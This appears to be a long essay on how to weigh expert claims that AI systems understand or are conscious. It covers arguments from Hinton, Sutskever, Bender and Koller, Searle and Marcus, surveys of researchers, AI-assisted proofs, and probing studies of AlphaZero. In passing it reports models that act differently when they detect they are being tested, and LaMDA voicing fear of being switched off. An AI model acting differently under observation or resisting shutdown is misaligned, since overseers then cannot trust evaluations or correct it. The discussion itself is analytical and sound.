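In all these experiments, the researchers could mark each judgement right or wrong. People outside the laboratory often get similar feedback, such as when a chatbot's code crashes or an opponent turns out to have used an engine. Practised people use this feedback to become very good at classifying a machine's outputs, and sometimes at predicting them. But none of the participants had to say whether Maia had a plan or whether GPT-4o understood the article it had written, and they could not have learned the answer from the marks. Someone could spend years telling AI text from human text with near-perfect accuracy without ever testing their beliefs about what happens inside a language model.

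Builders can fairly reply that this isn't true of them. An engineer who guesses why an engine chose a move can check the guess against the log. A researcher can test a guess about a neural network by changing an internal state, as researchers did with Claude's Golden Gate Bridge pattern. Pfungst learned about Hans the same way. He guessed the signal by watching, then gave it himself without asking a question, and the horse began to tap. If his guess had been wrong, he would have known within seconds.

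Someone who often makes such guesses, and writes them down before looking, could in time develop real intuitions about mechanisms. The order matters because an engineer who reads the explanation first can easily believe they would have guessed it. The guess also has to be about something the log or the intervention can settle. The log can show that a score dropped and the engine kept searching, but not whether the engine sensed danger. No intervention has yet shown whether there is something it is like to be the system.

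Even good feedback on mechanisms covers only the cases somebody has checked. A researcher who has correctly predicted how a small model adds numbers has earned some trust about addition in that model, and perhaps in similar models. If the same researcher spends an evening with a much larger model and becomes convinced that it understands moral philosophy, the earlier successes give little reason to trust that judgment, just as an auditor's skill with unpaid bills is little help in a fraud case. An outsider who hears a builder's opinion can therefore ask how many similar guesses the builder has made and how many were right. Years of experience are a poor substitute for that record, as von Osten's four years with Hans show.

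## Establish what experts claim about language models

An expert can build a track record only by making predictions that could turn out wrong. Claims that a model "understands" or "doesn't understand" are often too vague for that. Suppose a lawyer tries a chatbot on a few tenancy agreements and says that it understands leases. If she means competence, she is predicting that it will read new leases correctly about as often as a lawyer would, including badly drafted ones. If she means structural understanding, she is predicting that something inside the model represents which party owes which duty, and that swapping the parties in that internal state would change the answer to match. If she means human-like understanding, she is predicting that the model relies on the clauses a lawyer would cite, so its answer about repairs should change if the repairs clause is deleted but not if the pets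 clause is. If she means conscious understanding, nobody can yet say what observation would prove her wrong.

A colleague who replies that the chatbot only matches patterns should also make a prediction, such as naming a kind of lease that pattern matching will get wrong. Both should say which version they tried, because claims about language models go out of date within months.

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a way to test the competence claim. The tester fixes a set of questions, a passing grade, and a standard for what counts as a ridiculous answer. An agent understands the subject if it earns a passing grade and almost never gives a ridiculous answer, even if it gets some questions wrong or admits that it doesn't know. Nobody can ask every question, so the tester draws them at random. If one answer in a thousand were ridiculous, there would be only about a 5% chance of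 seeing no ridiculous answers to 3,000 random questions, so a clean run of that length is good evidence that the rate is lower. Explanations can shorten the test, because a good explanation of one answer also covers many similar questions. By this standard, no language model of 2024 understood a subject of any size. Block's lookup table would pass, however, because the result depends only on what the agent says.

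### Hinton and Sutskever on prediction

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) quotes Hinton's answer to people who dismiss chatbots with that phrase. Hinton said that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said. That's the only way." He concludes that training a network to predict well forces it to understand.

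In August 2024 Hinton said that people understand language "in much the same way as these large language models" (Buntz, 2024, *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*). He explained the theory behind this in a June 2025 lecture, summarised in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, where he used a tiny language model from 1985 to unify two theories of meaning. One theory treats a word's meaning as a bundle of features, and the other as its relations to other words. The model learned facts about two family trees. It developed features nobody had given it, such as a person's generation, and used them to complete facts it had not seen. He thinks large models do the same with far more features. This is a claim about structural understanding and doesn't depend on anyone's impressions from chatting with a model.

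Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar case. In a talk that Stanford eCorner (2023) published, he called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding". His best-known example, which Miessler, in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, dates to March 2023, is a detective novel. *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* transcribes it. On the last page the detective gathers everyone together and is about to reveal who did it, and the network has to predict the name. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

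1. The culprit's name depends on clues scattered through the whole book, and the nearby words don't give it away.
2. To predict the name reliably, a network has to work out what the characters wanted and what each of them could have done.
3. Training rewards better predictions, so it pushes the network towards working these things out.
4. Working them out is understanding the story.

The argument's weak point is the claim that a network could only get the culprit's name by understanding the novel. Experienced mystery readers often pick the culprit from the conventions of the genre, for example by suspecting the helpful doctor because nobody else does. If the novel is well known, the network's training data may also include reviews that give the ending away. One of Gelman's readers asked how Hinton could know that understanding was the only way, and added that someone who denies that ChatGPT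 understands could argue that understanding can't be necessary, since ChatGPT predicts well without it.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which a system reads an argument and picks the statement that fits it. One argument says that felons should be allowed to vote, so a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose that right for life. The choices are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, a Google language model from 2018, came close to human scores. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice whatever the argument said. When they altered the questions to remove this clue, BERT did no better than guessing. BERT is much smaller than current models, so its failure is poor evidence about them, but it shows that a network can find a shortcut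 that the people who wrote the test never noticed.

Training may also give a network very little reward for solving the crime. Guessing blindly among six suspects adds about 2.6 bits of prediction error, once, in a novel of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so finding the culprit would improve the network's average by about 0.00003 bits per token. Sutskever's defenders can answer that the same knowledge of who did what to whom helps to predict thousands of other words in the book. Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter made this point in reply to the post. He argued that a system has to keep track of who did what, and in what order, to use pronouns properly and give sensible answers, and he would call whatever keeps track of it a model of the world.

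Someone could test the argument by writing a new mystery and then changing a single clue so that it incriminates a different character. A network that has worked out the story should change its prediction of the culprit, and one that relies on genre conventions should not.

Gelman objects on different grounds. He says he often does something like autocomplete in research meetings, when a colleague's problem reminds him of an old one and he passes on what he remembers. This helps his colleagues, but it feels different from the careful reasoning he sometimes has to switch on. He suspects that Hinton always reasons carefully and so assumes that chatbots do too. But Gelman is comparing how the two kinds of thinking feel to him, and one of his readers pointed out that they might feel different even if they are the same.

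Sutskever has since added a large qualification, saying in the November 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever* that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he calls very fundamental. In an earlier conversation with its host, Dwarkesh Patel, he had argued that a good enough predictor could surpass people, since one could ask it what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. The two statements are compatible if prediction forces a network to understand what its training text covers but doesn't give it a person's ability to apply that understanding elsewhere. The detective argument would then support a narrower claim than "it understands".

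### Bender, Koller and the octopus

The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued the opposite. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces their dispute with other researchers to a blog post and a long quarrel on Twitter in 2018. In the paper that came out of it, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, claim that a system has "a priori no way to learn meaning" if its training contains nothing but form. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things people want to get across:

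M ⊆ E × I

M is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that it can convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, which are all she has. The octopus does not understand what she means.

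The argument has four steps:

1. Meaning connects language to something outside language.
2. The octopus, like a network trained only on text, has seen only the language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation between two things by seeing only one of them.
4. So the octopus has not learned meaning, and a sensitive enough test will expose it.

Critics' strongest objection is to the idea that one side of a relation reveals nothing about the other. People write about the world, so the world leaves patterns in what they write. Suppose a collection of letters mentions hundreds of train journeys and how long each one took. A patient reader could use those times to reconstruct a rough map, even if the letters didn't contain one. Bender and Koller could answer that the reader still couldn't point to any of the towns, just as they say the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The disagreement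 is about whether an accurate map counts as understanding before anyone has connected it to the actual places. It may meet the definition of structural understanding, since it represents the subject matter and the reader can use it to plan a journey.

Bender and Koller also reply to the suggestion that the octopus might keep giving sensible answers for ever. They say it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But the dispute over Block's machine showed that a system could produce sensible replies without either looking them up in a table or grasping what the speaker means.

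Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot answers it with pages of mostly sensible advice. This doesn't refute their 2020 thesis, because they define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs, labelled examples, or even the tests that programmers store alongside their code. Companies now train their models on images, on people's ratings, and on whether the code the models write runs correctly. It therefore takes a further argument to apply the octopus thought experiment to a chatbot of 2026, or to count that chatbot's successes as evidence against the thought experiment.

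One passage in the paper makes its thesis look hard to refute. Some programs learn to translate by training on texts in two languages that nobody has matched up. Bender and Koller write that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. A critic who wanted to refute them would need to know in advance which tasks do require understanding. Bender has not softened her position since. In *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she describes chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text.

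Searle's Chinese room, from the same 1980 paper as his remarks on adding machines, is a forerunner of the octopus thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. The answers are good enough to convince Chinese speakers. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because he could do this himself without understanding a word. The usual objection is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole may understand what the part does not. Searle replies that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand. He grants the room full competence, and any internal structure too, since the rulebook can be as elaborate as anyone likes. His question is whether the symbols mean anything to the system itself, and he judges this by what the person inside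 would be aware of understanding. Of the four senses of understanding, this is closest to conscious understanding, and no chatbot's performance could count for or against his argument.

### What LeCun, Chomsky and Marcus find missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks machines can't learn enough from text. In a 2022 essay quoted by Mitchell and Krakauer, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning predicted that a system trained on language alone would fall short of human intelligence even if its training lasted "until the heat death of the universe". They wrote that such systems are "doomed to a shallow understanding". LeCun still grants them some understanding, and his prediction, like the octopus argument, applies only to systems that learn from nothing but language. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

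The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote in The New York Times in March 2023, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, that ChatGPT could describe and predict but not explain, because explaining requires a sense of what could not be the case. They added that such programs learn human languages and humanly impossible ones with equal ease. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini et al., 2024) tested this second claim by training networks on English and on distorted versions of it, some with the words shuffled and some with rules that depended on counting words. The networks learned ordinary English more easily. They were small, and the distorted languages were only a sample of the impossible ones, but the result goes against the claim. Chomsky had a severe stroke in June 2023, so his verdict concerns the ChatGPT of that spring.

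The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mostly argues from mistakes. In *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM*, he wrote that language models "don’t truly understand multiplication" however much training data they get (Marcus, 2023). He was discussing a network with two billion parameters that still got many products of large numbers wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic examples. The mistakes are good evidence that this network had not learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length. They are weaker evidence about understanding in a broader sense, because most people who understand multiplication can't multiply 47,323 by 19,223 in their heads either. People make fewer mistakes with a pencil, and current models make fewer when they write out the steps or use a calculator.

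In February 2026, Marcus and several co-authors argued more generally that people in AI treat behaviour as decisive evidence of intelligence, although cognitive psychologists have long known that very different processes can produce similar behaviour (quoted in the blog post *Everything Seems All Right When We’re Poisoning Pigeons in the Park*, 2026). This is right, and it weakens the argument from mistakes as much as the argument from successes, because two systems can also make similar mistakes for different reasons.

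In a 2023 journal article surveying the debate, Mitchell and Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute suspect that "understanding" covers several things. They say people understand through concepts, which are compact models of causes. People can build these from little data and use them to imagine how things might have gone otherwise. Language models may instead draw on more statistical patterns than any human could handle. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether that could be a new, nonhuman form of understanding, suited to problems with vast records and no simple theory. Their view usefully replaces a yes-or-no question with predictions about where each form will fail. A system that relies on patterns should need far more examples than a person and break down when a familiar pattern stops holding, as BERT did. But if any sufficiently useful set of patterns counts as a form of understanding, no useful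 system could lack it. In 2025 the two, writing with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, proposed a stricter test for intelligence, which is doing more with less rather than accumulating abilities.

### Convictions formed in conversation

Sutskever's detective novel, Bender's octopus and Searle's Chinese room are theoretical arguments, and a reader can examine their premises regardless of how sure each expert feels. Other well-known statements began with an experience.

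Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, spent months in 2021 and 2022 testing LaMDA, a chatbot the company had not released. In June 2022 he told The Washington Post that it was sentient. "I know a person when I talk to it," he said, and he published a long conversation in which LaMDA described its feelings and its fear of being switched off. Google replied that the evidence didn't support him, and later fired him. Lemoine had technical training, but his evidence came from talking with the chatbot, as any user's would. One of his questions assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and a model trained to continue human conversations would probably go along with that whether or not it was sentient. Soon afterward, the writer Janelle Shane interviewed GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, in the same style about what it was like to be a squirrel, and it answered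 as if it were one.

The biologist Richard Dawkins came to a similar conclusion in 2026 after three days of talking to Claude. Olson (2026) reports in *AI's Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings* that Dawkins had asked Claude for its opinion of his unpublished novel and found the answer "so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that it moved him. A novelist is well placed to tell whether a reader has noticed what he put into the book, so Dawkins's reaction is decent evidence that Claude can comment competently on a novel. Concluding that Claude is conscious requires a separate argument.

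Hinton now makes the same claim. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* reports that at a debate in June 2025 he said language models were "quite close" to people in consciousness. Nick Frosst, his former protégé and a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called them "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". A year later Hinton told Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, "I believe they're already conscious." In October 2026 he said their subjective experience was on a par with that of humans, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿再抛悲观论* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview in The Daily Telegraph. According to the same report, LeCun calls talk of AI consciousness an illusion.

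Hinton's main evidence is that models behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them. Researchers describe such a model as "aware" of the test, and in everyday speech, he says, being aware means being conscious. His argument depends on the word "aware". A model can detect a test and act on it if some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. That would be a small but interesting kind of structural understanding. Critics deny that it requires any experience, and the behaviour doesn't settle the question. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom Kantrowitz quotes, compares believing that a language model is conscious to believing that a very convincing deepfake is real.

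Kantrowitz had interviewed Lemoine in 2022 and noticed that the public took the claim much more seriously when Hinton made it, although most still disagreed. One person wrote that Hinton was very likely wrong, but that his willingness to make such bets had made him who he is. The models had improved enormously in the four years between the two claims, which may explain part of the difference. But Hinton's achievements are in training networks, and they gave him no more opportunity than Lemoine had to find out which systems are conscious.

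Silly errors can produce equally strong convictions. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and machines, said in The Economist in June 2022 that GPT-3 was "cluelessly clueless". He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked it nonsense questions, including when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it had supplied a date. This showed that GPT-3 would answer nonsense questions, but not that it couldn't recognise them. Two years earlier Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, had given it examples in which the reply to every silly question was a stock phrase. GPT-3 then used the phrase for new silly questions and answered the sensible ones.

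About a year later, after the release of GPT-4, Hofstadter said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected machines to eclipse human beings soon. He had long believed that deep thinking requires loops in which a system acts back on itself, and he was baffled that so much could come from networks in which signals travel in one direction. (A language model does have a loop of a kind, since every word it produces becomes part of its next input.) That same summer, though, he wrote scathingly in The Atlantic about an essay that GPT-4 had composed in his voice. He was alarmed by what machines would be able to do, but he did not conclude that GPT-4 understood his work. Like Kasparov, he had held a theory about what such machines could never produce, and he changed his mind when one of them produced it.

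### What surveys of researchers asked

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software. The resulting paper, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), is often cited in this debate. The survey asked whether "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who answered, 51% agreed. Respondents had guessed, on average, that 49% would agree, which was close to the actual result.

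The question is about what is possible in principle. Someone could answer yes and still think that no model in 2022 understood anything. Michael and colleagues also chose not to define "understand" and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it. Many complained, though only 3 to 5% rejected any of the questions on understanding as ill-posed. Agreement rose to 67% for a model that also learns from images and other data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some respondents must believe that a model could learn to understand from text but that text-only tests couldn't show it.

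The 51% covers only the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, though Mitchell and Krakauer present it as covering all 480 people who completed the survey. These 327 were about 5% of the people who met that condition, and 58% of the 327 were in the United States. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Researchers in both places read the same papers and could try many of the same models, so part of the gap probably reflects differences in how they use the word "understand".

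Newer surveys cover related subjects. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median answers were 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. Neither survey updates the 51% figure, because the first concerns conscious understanding and the second future competence. Both also predate the mathematical results of 2026.

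### Mathematicians on AI proofs

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called one of the proofs, about the equations of fluid motion, "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", according to Scientific American.

Some expert judgements of language models' competence lasted only weeks. In July, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who specialises in computer-checked proof, told Fortune (2026) that AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. His claim was specific enough for later results to overtake it. In August, Schneier and a co-author wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) that the models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", and mentioned Claude's unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis,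 an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Both proofs exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Once the checker accepts a proof and people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the proof's correctness doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. This is the strongest evidence of competence in the debate, and it doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. But the checker examines only the finished proof, not how the system found it.

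Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, noted that OpenAI had not said in its October announcement whether the system had written each proof in one go or gone back and forth with Lean, how often it had failed, or what its training had included. Marcus thought the system could be a real step towards general intelligence or "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". The failure rate also matters for judging competence, because a handful of solved problems doesn't show what share of such problems the system can solve.

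Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Few people are better able to judge that, and if she is right, the system didn't copy the construction from the literature. But she can't tell from the proof whether the system had something like an idea or made an enormous number of attempts and used a checker to reject the bad ones. Kasparov likewise couldn't tell which kind of process had produced Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice.

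Alpöge saw more, because he worked with Claude for months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that a brilliant mathematician had directed the work, and judged that current AI could not have done it alone. The two accounts agree about most of what happened. Alpöge's guidance doesn't show that Claude needed it, and testing that would require running Claude on a comparable problem without a guide. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so there is reason to want the full record of the collaboration, though he took less credit in his remark than he could have.

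Buzzard told Fortune that understanding a piece of mathematics means you "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. This suggests a test that Lean doesn't perform, which is whether a system given only the central idea can rebuild the proof, adapt it to a neighbouring problem, and explain it to someone else. Evidence from the summer suggests that Claude explained mathematics poorly. In August, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, settling an old problem in geometry. Quanta Magazine quotes the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid describing the nearly 100-page paper, written using Claude, as "so poorly written". When Claude produced a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis that month, Anthropic says that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work to understand it. But bad writing is only weak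 evidence of bad understanding, because human mathematicians can also write badly about work they understand. Marcus also complained that the Riemann proof ran to 250,000 pages. Three days later, a version appeared with 76,000 lines of Lean instead of 17 million.

Mathematicians who use the models every day tend to make less dramatic claims. Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he asks the models for references, counterexamples and proofs, and that they still need considerable supervision. When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find the mistake, then reads the argument critically himself. He doesn't count the models' agreement as a vote, because their errors are not independent. He is judging how reliable the models are in his own field, and because he checks their answers, he can find out when his judgement is wrong.

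The table restates the main claims as predictions. Some experts named a test for their claim, and for the others the table uses the test closest to what they said.

| Claim | Sense of understanding | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prediction requires understanding (Hinton, Sutskever) | Structural | In a new mystery, changing the decisive clue changes the predicted culprit | The network predicts just as well from cues that have nothing to do with the plot |
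| Form alone can't teach meaning (Bender and Koller) | Structural, with a link to things outside language | A system trained only on text fails a sensitive enough test | A system trained only on text handles new situations as well as one that also learned from the world |
| Language alone gives shallow understanding (LeCun) | Human-like | Text-only systems go on misjudging physical situations that people find easy | A text-only system predicts and plans in such situations as well as a person |
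| Language models don't learn language as people do (Chomsky) | Human-like | They learn impossible languages as easily as English | They learn impossible languages less easily, as Kallini and colleagues found in small networks |
| Models don't truly understand multiplication (Marcus) | Competence and structural | Errors multiply as the numbers get longer | Accuracy holds for lengths that the training never covered |
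| Machines may have their own modes of understanding (Mitchell and Krakauer) | Structural, but not human-like | People and models fail on different problems and need different amounts of data | Models learn from as few examples as people do and make the same mistakes |
| The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is correct and new (OpenAI, Moshkovitz) | Competence | Lean accepts it, and nobody finds the construction in earlier work | A fault in the formal statement, or an older paper with the same construction |
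| Current models are conscious (Hinton, Dawkins; Lemoine of LaMDA) | Conscious | Nothing that both sides accept as a test | Nothing that both sides accept as a test |

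## Compare impressions with the inside of game-playing networks

Claims about language models are hard to test partly because nobody can write down exactly what it would take to represent a lease or a murder mystery. Chess is easier because players talk about material (the total value of a side's pieces), king safety and mobility, and a short program can compute a number for each from any position. Researchers can then look for the same numbers inside a network that plays chess.

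### What strong players said about AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It combines search with a single network that both suggests moves and estimates who will win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that the system won 155 of 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish and lost six. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

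In the *Science* editorial *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, Kasparov (2018) admitted he was pleased that AlphaZero had "a dynamic, open style like my own". He wrote that it put active pieces ahead of material and preferred positions that looked risky and aggressive to him. He argued that ordinary programs reflect their programmers' prejudices, but AlphaZero programs itself, so "its style reflects the truth". It had calculated far less than its opponent, so he attributed its victory to "superior understanding".

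The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of the games with Natasha Regan, also noticed how little weight AlphaZero seemed to give material. He told Silver and colleagues that it played with a "very human sense of consistent purpose" and was at its best in positions that have no calculable solution and require "feeling", "insight" or "intuition".

Kasparov and Sadler were well qualified to say that AlphaZero gives up pawns for active pieces, and anyone can check this in the games. Saying that it has "understanding", "purpose" or "intuition" is a claim about what produced the moves. Kasparov had an argument for his claim. A program that wins while examining far fewer positions than its opponent must either judge positions better or choose better ones to examine. But this doesn't show what the program's judgement consists of.

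### Probing for human chess concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players use. They trained a new version of the network and saved copies of it over a million training steps. The main part of the network has 20 layers, and each layer turns a position into 16,384 numbers. They took their concepts from the components of Stockfish's hand-written scoring formula and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

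Their probes were about as simple as a probe can be. Each one multiplies a layer's numbers (z) by weights (w) and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

For most concepts, McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights to bring this estimate as close as possible to the true value in 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turned the sum into a probability. They then scored each probe on 30,000 other positions, where 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant no better than always guessing the average. They repeated this for every layer and for many copies of the network saved during training, which showed when a concept became readable and how deep in the network.

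Many concepts could barely be read from the network until about 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rose quickly through the early layers and usually levelled off by about the tenth. The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports a score above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall evaluation from 64,000 steps onwards. The opponent's threats of immediate checkmate kept getting easier to read all the way through the network, which suggests that it works out some consequences of the opponent's possible moves.

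Stockfish's measures of threats and material imbalance were easiest to read in the early layers of a well-trained network and then faded. Perhaps the network discarded the information after using it, or stored it in a form these probes couldn't read. Concepts involving pawns scored worst, and a few stayed near zero throughout. The penalty on the weights may be part of the reason, because information about pawns is spread over many squares. Most of what the later layers compute remains unexplained.

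McGrath and colleagues also tested which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of who would win. When they used only the difference in piece counts, the value of each piece settled close to the one in beginners' books after 128,000 training steps. When they used broader concepts, material mattered early, while king safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

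This partly supports Kasparov's remark about active pieces. Mobility helps to predict the network's evaluation, and Stockfish's material score becomes harder to predict from the later layers, as one would expect if AlphaZero values material differently. The conventional piece values don't contradict him, since a player can value pieces conventionally and still sacrifice them readily.

His claim that the style reflects the truth holds up less well. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that differed only in their random starting point. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, and many strong players consider them equally good. Two runs gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. If the moves really are equally good, the truth about chess can't explain why each run preferred one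 so strongly. Training without the programmers' prejudices still allowed preferences that came from chance.

### What a probe can miss or invent

A probe can succeed even when the network has not worked out the concept. The board contains everything needed to compute king safety, so a powerful enough probe could do the computation itself from almost any scrambled copy of the position, rather than find the answer in the network.

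Researchers can reduce this danger by using a simple probe, and measure it with a control task. In the control task that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed for language models in 2019, the researcher keeps the network's internal states but gives each word a random label. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The probe's success on the real labels is evidence about the network only to the extent that it exceeds its success on the random ones.

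McGrath and colleagues made similar comparisons. Probes trained to predict random labels scored zero everywhere. For many concepts, probes on the raw board or on an untrained network also scored low, so training must have made those concepts easier to read.

A control task can't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. The network might instead track something correlated with king safety, such as the number of defenders near the king, and a probe can't always distinguish the two. McGrath and colleagues accept that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

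The usual reply is to intervene, but this is hard in chess for reasons given in the preprint. Suppose the opponent can capture a queen that is shielding its king from attack. Moving the queen away removes the threat to the queen but puts the king in check, so the researcher has changed two concepts at once. Directly changing the network's internal numbers avoids this problem but may put the network into a state that no real position produces. If the network then plays nonsense, that reveals little about how it normally works.

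In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues identified directions in AlphaZero's internal numbers that corresponded to textbook strategic themes. When they nudged the numbers in one of these directions, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. The directions that identified their theme most reliably helped most. So at least some of these human concepts can influence AlphaZero's choice of move, but how much it relies on them in an ordinary game is still unknown.

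### Kramnik's reading of the games

One of McGrath's co-authors was Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. Before he saw any of the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. There were three pairings, with 100 games for each.

Kramnik thought the 16,000-step version had a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, while the 32,000-step version had a solid grasp of material. He thought the next version improved mainly in its understanding of king safety, and the last was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. The analysis of the network's estimates shows much the same order, with material first and substantial weight on king safety and threats later.

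Few other experts have recorded such a judgement before seeing the evidence from inside the machine. But people also learn to count pieces before they learn to judge attacks, so Kramnik might have guessed the same order from his experience of human beginners. His success would be stronger evidence if AlphaZero had learned in an order that no chess teacher would expect.

He also remarked that tactical skill seemed to develop before positional skill (tactics are short forcing sequences, and positional play aims at slower advantages). To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the team had the versions play 1,000 games from each set. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, but it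 may be weaker than that, because the quiet openings produced many more draws, and draws shrink the measured gap between two players whatever they have learned.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A list of human concepts can't reveal ideas that humans don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore started from AlphaZero's own choices. Its search produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. They looked for a direction v in the network's numbers along which positions in the preferred line (z⁺) score at least as high as those in a rejected line (z⁻):

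v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, so that it would use few of the network's numbers. They call such a direction a concept. Some concepts represent something the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece, and for these they reverse the inequality.

Schut and colleagues filtered out candidates that were useless or already familiar. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in puzzles illustrating it, and trained that version on the puzzles. They kept the concept only if this version learned to solve new puzzles of the same kind, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because the network's states during human games could account for them about as well as its states during AlphaZero's own games. This second test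 checks only what appears in a sample of games, so an idea could pass it even if grandmasters know it but rarely get to play it.

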